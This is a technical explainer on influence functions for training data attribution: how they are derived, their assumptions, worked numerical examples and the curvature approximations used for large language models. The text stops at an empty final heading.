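# Influence functions and how early training examples persist in later model states

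## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to a training example

Training data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour of a machine-learning model, and how much each contributed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists debugging, selecting training data and paying the owners of that data among the uses of attribution. One way to make the estimate is with an influence function, which uses the finished model to predict how that model would differ if one training example had carried less weight or had been absent.

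The idea comes from statistics, where analysts applied it to models that had few parameters and whose results did not depend on the order of the data. Large language models train on text in sequence, often only once, and trillions of words can follow an early document. This raises the question of whether early documents become harder to trace as training continues.

### How training works

A neural network computes its output from a large set of numbers, its parameters. OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a billion of them. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps. At each step a loss function measures how badly the model predicts some examples. For a language model the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each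 parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The examples used in one step form a batch. The rule as written is stochastic gradient descent, but most current language models use AdamW, a variant that also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter.

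The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how the loss curves in each direction from that point. It has one row and one column for every parameter, so for OLMo 2 1B it would have about a billion of each.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated one stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at one point in training, every 1,000 updates. The stage consists of 23,852 updates, each on a batch of about 2.1 million tokens (512 chunks of 4,096 tokens). The Allen Institute ran the stage with three different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. Here it fixes the order of the data, and in a run from scratch it usually fixes the starting parameters as well. Runs that differ only in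 their seed end with somewhat different parameters. This variation is called seed noise, and small differences in hardware arithmetic can add to it.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 went through their 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text once, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), and the largest version, 32B, made about one and a half passes.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a huge, varied body of text. Post-training comes last and uses far less data, aimed at the behaviour the developer wants. For OLMo 2 1B, post-training consists of practice on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Mid-training comes between the two and typically mixes general text with more specialised material such as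 code and mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase. The 23,852 updates above are OLMo 2 1B's mid-training.

The learning rate changes during training, following a schedule. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common one in which the rate climbs to its peak during a short warm-up, sometimes stays constant for a long stretch, and then decays. The fastest part of the decay often coincides with mid-training, when, according to *ReMiT* (2026), the rate drops from its plateau to nearly zero. The same gradient moves the parameters further when the learning rate is high. After warm-up, an earlier document therefore usually gets a larger step than a later one, and it is also followed by more training, so a simple comparison of early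 and late documents does not separate the two effects.

### The counterfactual question

Attribution by influence rests on a counterfactual: what would the model do if it had never trained on this example? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question to neural networks in this form. To make it exact, take a query, meaning the test example or output that needs explaining. Train one model on all the data and another on all the data except one example. Then

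leave-one-out effect = query's loss without the example − query's loss with the example

A positive value means that leaving the example out makes the model worse on the query. An influence score estimates this value and has the same sign.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with a single parameter. The parameter starts at 0 and is the model's guess at a number. The loss on a value y is half the squared distance between the parameter and y, so the gradient is the parameter minus y. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the value 3 moves the parameter to 0.3, and a second step, on the value 1, moves it to 0.37. Without the 3, the parameter would end at 0.1. For a query with the value 2, the loss is about 1.33 with the 3 in the training data and 1.81 without it, so the 3 has a leave-one-out effect of about +0.48.

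The order matters even in this tiny case. When the 3 comes first, it moves the parameter by 0.3, and the later step reduces that effect by a tenth, leaving a difference of 0.27. When the 3 comes second, it moves the parameter by 0.29, and no later step reduces the effect.

The definition requires a new training run for every example, which would take too much compute for a large language model. Influence functions avoid retraining by using gradients and the Hessian at the end of training. Classical theory also assumes that the order of the data doesn't affect the result. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption fails for language models that make a single pass through the data and stop before they converge. An influence function computed at the final parameters gives two identical documents the same score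 even if the model saw one on the first day of training and the other on the last. Wang, Song and colleagues instead ask what happens when an example is removed from one particular training step.

Seed noise is a further difficulty. If two models differ both in one training example and in their random choices, the effect of the random choices can easily hide the effect of the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, judged a single pair of runs too noisy to be useful. They instead trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the average performance of the models trained on it with the average of those that weren't. This removes most of the noise, but training so many models is practical only when they are small.

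Banaei and colleagues kept the randomness fixed by repeating OLMo 2 1B's official mid-training with the same seed and data order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents they chose. The Allen Institute's released run served as the model without those documents. The outcome of one particular run differs from an average over many runs, however, and a method can predict either one well and the other badly.

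### Influence, memorisation, membership and similarity

Influence is easy to confuse with three other relations between a model and a text. Suppose a cook once read an article that said pasta water should be salty, and has salted it ever since. The article influenced her because her dinners would taste different if she hadn't read it, though she may not remember a word of it.

Researchers often count a text as memorised when a model can reproduce it, and by that standard repetition increases memorisation. Zhang and colleagues instead define memorisation counterfactually, as how much better a model predicts a document when that document was in its training data. This is the document's influence on itself. Heavily repeated text scores low on this measure, because a model trained without one copy still trains on the others. A model may therefore recite a passage perfectly even though the leave-one-out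 effect of each copy is close to zero.

The same experiments also measured how training on one document affected the models' accuracy on others. Training on one news report raised accuracy by about 38 percentage points on a held-out copy of the report from a second web address. Training on a report of an ice hockey game raised accuracy by about 7 points on a differently worded report of the same game. Accuracy on a typical held-out document barely depended on any single training document.

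A text can be in a model's training data without having much effect on the model. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It can go wrong in both directions, because a model may show little sign of a text it trained on and may assign high probability to one it never trained on. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a coin flip decided which of two closely matched documents went into the training data. Training once on a document that was new to the model raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information) relative to its held-out partner. But arXiv preprints that were in neither run's data also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the altered run had trained on other papers of the same kind.

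Similarity is a relation between two texts and doesn't depend on a model. Two newspapers may carry nearly identical reports of a fire, but someone who read only one of them learned about the fire from that one. The same problem arises in *DataDignity* (2026), a benchmark for finding the sources of language models' answers, because a document that closely resembles an answer may not be the one that supplied the crucial fact. According to Koh and Liang, influence differs from resemblance partly because it also depends on how badly the model fits the training example and how strongly the rest of the data resists the change that example would produce. In their test on handwritten digits, some training images worsened the prediction for a test image with the same label.

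### Small effects and poor estimates

"Hard to trace" can mean that an old example's true effect on the final model is small. The model may have learned the same things from later documents, or later updates may have undone the change. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing, which keeps more of its effect if hardly any documents on the subject follow than if many do. If an example's true effect is small, even a perfect method would give it a low score.

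A training example can have a real effect on a model that an attribution method estimates poorly. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a method's error as the gap between its score and the true effect, measured by retraining without the example. A method may misjudge an example that mattered a good deal because it leaves out part of the training procedure or approximates a curved path by a straight line.

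These two possibilities call for different evidence. Testing whether an effect has shrunk requires comparing models trained with and without the example, ideally at several checkpoints, but it doesn't require an influence method. Testing whether the estimates are poor requires both influence scores and retraining results for the same examples. Without retraining, low scores for early documents are compatible with both explanations.

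Seed noise complicates both kinds of test. When the true effect is smaller than the noise, retraining measures it unreliably, and a good method can appear to fail because it is being compared with a result that is mostly noise. Banaei and colleagues warn that a failed membership test may only mean that the chosen statistic missed evidence that was there.

### The measures

Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.39 between a document's number of near-duplicates and its counterfactual memorisation score. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line.

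Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. Deng and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. At one learning rate, the scores from an existing method had a Spearman correlation of 0.372 with the retraining results, while the scores from their corrected method had a correlation of 0.734. Both methods were compared with the same retraining results, so the difference came from their estimates.

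Neither correlation is affected by a constant error of scale. Scores that are all ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with the truth, so a correlation cannot show how large an effect is or whether it has faded.

Membership tests use other measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of members a test detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a given share of non-members, often 1%. A test can do fairly well on the first measure and poorly on the second. When Banaei and colleagues used the Allen Institute's matching run for comparison, their main test had an AUC of 0.767 but detected only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%,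 where guessing would detect 1%.

### Origins

In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how far a statistic such as the mean moves when one value is given a tiny amount of extra weight. Statisticians working on regression also worried that a few unusual cases could determine a fitted line. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) extended the approach to groups of cases and tried it on data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Koh and Liang (2017) took the formula from Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) and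 applied it to neural networks, using methods that avoid writing out the Hessian.

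## Deriving and computing the classical influence function

The formula that Koh and Liang took from Cook and Weisberg gives the rate at which the best-fitting parameters move when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount. We can then estimate the effect of removing the example by assuming that the parameters would keep moving at that rate until its weight reached zero.

### The derivation

Write L for the total training loss, the sum of the losses on all the training examples, and ℓ for the loss on the one example of interest. Both depend on the parameters θ. Adding a small weight ε to the example gives a new loss:

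L(θ) + ε ℓ(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original loss, and at ε = −1 the example has dropped out. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new loss. The gradient, written ∇, is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Two things contribute to that derivative. The parameters move, which changes ∇L at a rate equal to the Hessian times the speed of the movement, and the example's own gradient enters with more weight. At ε = 0 the two contributions must cancel:

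H (dθ/dε) + g = 0

Here H is the Hessian of L and g is the gradient of the example's loss, both at the trained parameters. Solving for the speed gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small step there makes the fit to the other examples much worse. They move further where the loss is nearly flat.

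Removing the example takes ε from 0 to −1, so the estimated change in the parameters is +H⁻¹g. To turn this into a change in the query's loss, multiply by the query's gradient q, which gives the rate at which that loss changes as each parameter moves:

influence score = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The notation qᵀ means that the matching entries of the two lists are multiplied together and summed.

The score has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because they measured the effect of adding weight. Many papers define the training loss as an average over n examples, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n. Some omit the factor 1/n, which makes every score n times larger but doesn't change the ranking.

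Scoring a whole training set for one query requires computing H⁻¹q only once, then taking its dot product with each example's gradient. With n training examples and p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, so practical methods avoid doing so directly.

### What the derivation assumes

The first step sets the gradient to zero, so training must have converged. θ(ε) must also be a single point that retraining would reach. Koh and Liang ensured this by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Solving for dθ/dε requires an invertible Hessian, because if the loss is completely flat in some direction, the equation doesn't determine how far the parameters move that way. Using the effect of a tiny change in weight to estimate the effect of full removal also assumes that the effect grows linearly with the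 change in weight.

Neural networks usually violate the first three conditions. Developers stop training before convergence, the loss has many low points, and most of the Hessian's eigenvalues (the loss's curvatures along separate directions) are close to zero, with some below it. The usual remedy for the last problem is damping, which adds a small positive number to the Hessian's diagonal. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues) examines an image classifier whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 0.0001, far too small to cancel it.

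Schioppa and colleagues also proved that the formula holds under a weaker condition than convexity. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible at the trained parameters, then the slightly reweighted loss has a point of zero gradient nearby, and −H⁻¹g gives the direction and speed of that point's movement. Convexity further guarantees that a model retrained from scratch would end up at that point, whereas without convexity retraining may lead somewhere else.

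### A regression with three points

A regression small enough to work by hand satisfies every assumption except the straight-line one. It fits y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), using half the squared error as the loss. The best θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 23/14 ≈ 1.643.

For each point, the gradient is x(θx − y) and the second derivative is x². The Hessian is therefore a single number, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. At the third point, the line predicts 4.929 but the actual value is 6, so the gradient is 3 × (4.929 − 6) = −3.214. Dividing by 14 gives an estimated change in θ of −0.230 if the point is removed. The actual change would be −0.643, because the other two points lie on the line y = x and θ would fall to 1.

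| Point removed | Gradient | Leverage | Estimated change in θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.643 | 0.071 | +0.046 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | +2.571 | 0.286 | +0.184 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | −3.214 | 0.643 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

The estimate is good for the first point and poor for the third because removing a point also removes its share of the curvature. The formula uses the full Hessian of 14, but without the third point the Hessian is 5, and −3.214 / 5 gives the exact change in θ, −0.643. This change is not linear in the point's weight. Removing the first half of the weight lowers θ by 0.169, and removing the second half lowers it by 0.474.

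The share of the curvature that a point contributes, here x²/14, is its leverage. It also measures how closely the fitted line follows that point: raising the third y-value by 1 would raise the line's prediction there by 0.643. For a least-squares fit the correction is exact:

true change in θ = estimated change / (1 − leverage)

The same factor appears in Cook's 1977 paper, whose measure combines a point's residual, the gap between the observed and fitted values, with the ratio of its leverage to one minus its leverage. Both parts are needed to identify the most influential point. In data relating US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest scaled residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, but removing 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, would move the fit most.

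Turning a parameter change into a change in loss introduces a second approximation. A query at x = 2 with the value 4 has a loss of 0.255 and a gradient of −1.429 at the fitted θ. The influence score of the third point is (−1.429) × (−0.230) = +0.328, while the true leave-one-out effect is +1.745. The missing curvature accounts for part of the gap. Even with the exact parameter change, the straight-line estimate would be only +0.918, because the query's loss also curves upward as θ falls. For the first point, the score and the true effect are both −0.066.

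Leverages in an ordinary least-squares fit add up to the number of parameters, so with few parameters and many examples, the average leverage is small and the correction hardly matters. It matters more when the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied the correction to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The correction is no longer exact there, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, refitted the models and compared the results with the estimates. The standard formula typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled scores were close to the true values. The gap narrowed when examples far outnumbered parameters. It also narrowed under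 strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

In another test, they added a mislabelled image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training data. The standard formula underestimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. This is a problem for anyone using influence to look for bad data, because unusual examples often have high leverage.

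Scores for single examples can be added to estimate the effect of removing a group, but the errors grow. Removing the first two points of the regression together raises θ by 0.357. The standard estimates sum to 0.230. The rescaled ones sum to 0.307, which is still too low because the rescaling corrects for each point's own curvature but not for the removal of the other point. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. The estimates were often far too small, but their Spearman correlations with the true effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, so the ranking can be useful even when the sizes are wrong. The formula doesn't guarantee a good ranking, however. All the models tested were logistic regressions or their multi-class equivalents,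 and Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimates are not consistently related to the true effects.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

The 2017 experiments that brought influence functions into machine learning used small models. Koh and Liang first trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a test image the model misclassified, they took the 500 training images with the largest influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely.

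They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and they had to damp its Hessian with a value of 0.01. Across the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they removed each image and continued training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. This makes it more likely that the new model stays near the point the formula describes. According to Schioppa and colleagues, later studies of deep networks found only low correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining.

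The third model was a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. With this loss, the formula greatly overestimated the effects. Rounding the corner very slightly, only for the influence calculation, gave a correlation of 0.95.

Koh and Liang also used influence to find the cause of a model's errors. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a training set of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. Looking at the model's parameters would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one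 marking a patient as a child.

A model that depends heavily on a few training examples is vulnerable to anyone who can alter them. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a classifier of dogs and fish, training only its final layer. They calculated how small changes to a training image would affect the prediction on a chosen test image, then used the results to alter training images in ways a person could not see. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, with each test image attacked separately. Changing ten reversed all but one.

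### Self-influence

The query can be the training example itself. The score is then

self-influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

and it estimates how much the model's loss on an example would rise if the example were left out of training. This is closely related to the counterfactual memorisation that Zhang and colleagues measured by training many models. When all the curvatures are positive, self-influence can't be negative. In the three-point regression it is 0.030 for the first point, 0.472 for the second and 0.738 for the third.

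A high self-influence value means that the model fits an example largely because it trained on it, which is typical of mislabeled examples. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails by flipping the spam label on a random 10% of them. They then simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than checking emails at random or in order of highest loss. Ranking by self-influence also needs no test data.

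### Examples with large gradients

The influence score is linear in the training example's gradient g, so if one example's gradient is ten times as long as another's and points the same way, all its scores are ten times as large. Examples that the model fits badly usually have long gradients, so mislabelled and unusual examples tend to rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this tendency in *RelatIF* by finding the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test digits under a logistic regression. Only 2,704 different training images appeared, so the same images were often repeated. The model fitted these images badly, giving their correct labels an average probability of 0.168.

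Their remedy divides each score by a measure of how much the training example affects the model as a whole. One version divides by the length of H⁻¹g, the estimated movement of the parameters. The other divides by the square root of self-influence. Both turn the score into a form of cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the example's effect but not its size. Suppose the Hessian is the identity matrix and the query's gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (3, 20) has a raw score of 3, and one with gradient (2, 0) has a raw score of 2. Dividing by length changes the scores to about 0.15 and 1, which reverses their order.

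The self-influence version raised the number of different training images at the top of the rankings to 8,776, and the average probability of their correct labels to 0.938. The change was also clear in a small network that classified surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the raw scores picked out Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai, while the normalised scores picked out names like Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

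For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit model without the top-ranked training image. Removing the image with the highest raw score raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0086 when the scores were normalised using self-influence. But it also moved the model's parameters about ten times as far. The normalised ranking therefore picks an example that has slightly less effect on the query but is much more specific to it.

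In current work on language models, Sindlinger and colleagues likewise scale the gradients to unit length after correcting for curvature, following an earlier method called TrackStar, so that outliers don't dominate. Normalisation suits a search for relevant examples, but it discards the size of the effect. A normalised score therefore no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect, and it can't show whether an early document's effect on the final model has shrunk.

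### Why the order of the data drops out

The score qᵀH⁻¹g combines three quantities that are all computed at the final parameters. It has no term for when the model trained on an example or for the learning rate at that step. Identical examples have the same g, so they receive equal scores, which Wang and colleagues criticised.

The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how wrong this can be. The parameter again starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. This time the model takes one step on the value 3, twenty on the value 1, and one more on the value 3. The parameter ends at 1.123.

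Skipping the first step would lower the final parameter by 0.033, because each of the 21 later steps reduces the early effect by a tenth. Skipping the last step would lower it by 0.209, more than six times as much. The formula gives the same estimate for both copies of the 3, because each has a gradient of 1.123 − 3 = −1.877 and the Hessian of the total loss is 22, one for each training value. The estimate is a decrease of 0.085, which is too large for the first copy and too small for the last.

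If training continued until the parameter settled at the average of all 22 values, their order would no longer matter, and removing either 3 would lower the average by 0.087. The estimate is much closer to this change. Giving both copies the same score is an error here only because training stopped before the parameter settled.

The order of the data can still affect scores indirectly, since a different order would usually produce different final parameters. A document's score also depends on how well the final model fits it. If the model still fits a recently seen document closely, that document's gradient is small, so it could score lower than an older document that the model now predicts badly, even if the recent one had the larger effect on the model.

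## Approximating curvature in large models

An influence score requires H⁻¹q, the query's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian. The models in Koh and Liang's first tests had a few thousand parameters. In a language model, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters, and its Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than a petabyte, and inverting the matrix would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations. The widely used K-FAC method approximates the same layer's curvature with two matrices totaling about 34 million entries. Reducing the Hessian this much discards information about the loss, and approximation methods differ in what they discard.

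### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Most methods begin by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The loss depends on the model's outputs, which for a language model are the scores it gives to each possible next token, and the outputs depend on the parameters. Differentiating twice through this chain gives two terms for each training example:

H = sum over examples of (JᵀCJ + Σₖ rₖ ∇²uₖ)

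Here J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, C is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output uₖ. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps JᵀCJ and drops the term containing rₖ, which treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. The dropped term is close to zero if the model fits every example almost perfectly. A language model never fits its text that closely, because the next token is often unpredictable, but the contributions to the dropped term can partly cancel.

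The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix can differ even in a model with only two weights, a and b, in successive layers. In this example, the model's output is ab, both weights are 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target of 4. Along the direction in which both weights increase equally, the true curvature is −1 but the Gauss-Newton curvature is 2. If the target were 1, the model would fit it perfectly and the two matrices would be identical.

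Gauss-Newton curvature is never negative, which removes the problem that Schioppa and colleagues found in their image classifier. But the Gauss-Newton matrix G is as large as the Hessian and can still be flat in some directions. Damping adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so G becomes G + λI. The inverse then multiplies the component of the query's gradient along a direction with curvature σ by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. Suppose λ is 0.01 and three directions have curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0.001. Damping reduces the multiplier by 0.1% in the first direction, by 9% in the second, and from 1,000 to 91 in the third.

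Damping adds almost no computation, but it has the same effect as penalising a retrained model for moving away from the original parameters. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining under that penalty.

This could matter especially for early examples, because under plain gradient descent their effects last longest in the flat directions, where damping reduces the estimate most. In the earlier one-parameter model, which had a curvature of 1, each later step reduced an early effect by 10%. With a curvature of 0.001, each step would reduce it by only 0.01%.

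Researchers usually choose λ by a rule of thumb. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

### Iterative solvers

A program can multiply the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix by a vector without constructing the matrix, with an amount of computation comparable to that of a gradient. An iterative solver uses these products to refine an estimate of H⁻¹q.

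Conjugate gradient chooses each correction so that it doesn't undo the earlier ones. It needs accurate products, which require a pass over the training data at each step, and it copes badly with noisy products estimated from small batches. LiSSA, the solver behind many early influence scores, uses small batches by design. It extends the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … from numbers to matrices by repeating the update

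x ← x − α(G + λI)x + αq

where α is a step size and each step estimates G from a new random batch. LiSSA averages several such runs to reduce the noise.

The steepest direction limits the step size, so progress in the flat directions is slow. With the three curvatures above, no damping and a step size of 0.1, the solver finishes the steepest direction in one step. After 100 steps it has covered 63% of the distance in the middle direction and 1% in the flattest. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that stopping after J steps acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ), which here is 0.1. Stopping the solver early therefore damps the score even if the user doesn't intend it to.

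Given enough steps, an iterative solver discards only what the user chose to damp. But it may need thousands of steps, and it has to start again for every query.

Arnoldi iteration does most of its computation once and reuses the result for many queries. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, and after each multiplication removes the component along earlier vectors. The resulting small set of directions captures the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. The method keeps the leading directions, expresses every gradient in terms of them, and divides each component by the corresponding eigenvalue. It discards everything outside those directions, including most directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues used it in 2022 on image models with 300 million parameters, the largest models analysed with influence functions until then,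 according to Grosse and colleagues.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, began as a way to speed up training. It exploits the form of a linear layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is dᵢaⱼ, where a is the list of the layer's inputs and d is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. The layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore an average of products, which K-FAC replaces with a product of averages. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) writes the step in this form, apart from the choice of letters:

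E[aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ddᵀ] = A ⊗ S

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the matrix on its left by the whole matrix on its right. For the true Gauss-Newton matrix, the slopes d are computed using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, not the next tokens in the training text.

The inverse splits in the same way, into A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a matrix with the same shape as the weights, then the layer's part of H⁻¹q is approximately

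S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, inverting both factors takes roughly 10¹¹ operations, about ten orders of magnitude fewer than inverting the full matrix.

K-FAC discards two kinds of information. It treats each layer separately, so it ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. In the two-weight model above, this halves the Gauss-Newton curvature along the direction in which both weights grow, from 2 to 1. K-FAC also treats a layer's inputs as independent of the slopes. For example, a layer with one weight might have an input and slope of 2 for one training token and 1 for another. The true average of a²d² is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d², which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. It underestimates the curvature here because the larger input coincides with the larger slope.

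EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this error. It first finds the eigenvectors of the two factors, A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ. Pairing each eigenvector of S with each eigenvector of A gives a full set of directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead measures it, as the average squared gradient along that direction:

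sᵢⱼ = E[(Q_Sᵀ d aᵀ Q_A)ᵢⱼ²]

To apply the inverse, it rotates V into these directions, divides each entry by its own sᵢⱼ + λ, and rotates back:

V′ᵢⱼ = (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A)ᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ + λ), and the result is Q_S V′ Q_Aᵀ

In the single-weight example, the corrected curvature is 8.5, which is exact because there is only one direction. In a real layer, the directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them. The correction requires another pass over the data and stores one more number per weight, so the example layer needs about 50 million numbers instead of 34 million.

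Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately between the attention layers. Once they had approximated the curvature, most of the remaining computation went into finding a gradient for every candidate training sequence. They kept compressed gradients for dozens of queries in memory so that they could use each training gradient for all of those queries, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

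### Projecting the gradients

Saving the training gradients would avoid recomputing them for each batch of queries, but each gradient is as large as the model. Random projection makes them small enough to store. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix, which TRAK builds from the shorter vectors, is also small enough to invert.

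For a large layer, the random matrix is itself a problem because reducing the example layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra and TrackStar instead keep the gradient as a matrix and project each side separately. Two random 64 by 4,096 matrices, with about half a million entries in total, reduce it to a 64 by 64 block, which also has 4,096 numbers. LoGra performs this projection with small extra layers attached to the model's linear layers.

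TrackStar scales gradients to unit length and also adjusts them using the optimiser's running averages of squared gradients. It estimates curvature from a mixture of training and query gradients, which reduces the weight of directions that dominate across the queries. Its curvature matrix uses the actual next tokens in the text rather than tokens sampled from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this matrix only loosely approximates the Hessian.

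Preserving dot products doesn't guarantee that the scores survive, because the method inverts a matrix after projecting it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out how large the projection must be. Without damping, it needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent directions with non-zero curvature. In a model with more parameters than training examples, that number is typically close to the number of examples, so the projection has to grow with the dataset. With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension:

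effective dimension = sum over directions of σ / (σ + λ)

Steep directions each add almost 1 to the effective dimension, and very flat ones add almost 0. The three curvatures in the earlier example, with λ at 0.01, have an effective dimension of about 2. Projecting the two sides separately saves memory but needs more dimensions for the same accuracy. Under Hu and colleagues' guarantees, halving the error takes about four times as many dimensions with an ordinary projection and about sixteen times as many with a two-sided one.

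The stored gradients still take up a lot of space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) approximated each projected gradient block as the product of one column and one row, so a 64 by 64 block takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. They also kept only the leading directions of the curvature matrix and treated the rest as having no curvature beyond the damping. The space saved let them use larger projections. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety in language models to their training data, stores gradients the same way, using 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

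### Scoring without an inverse

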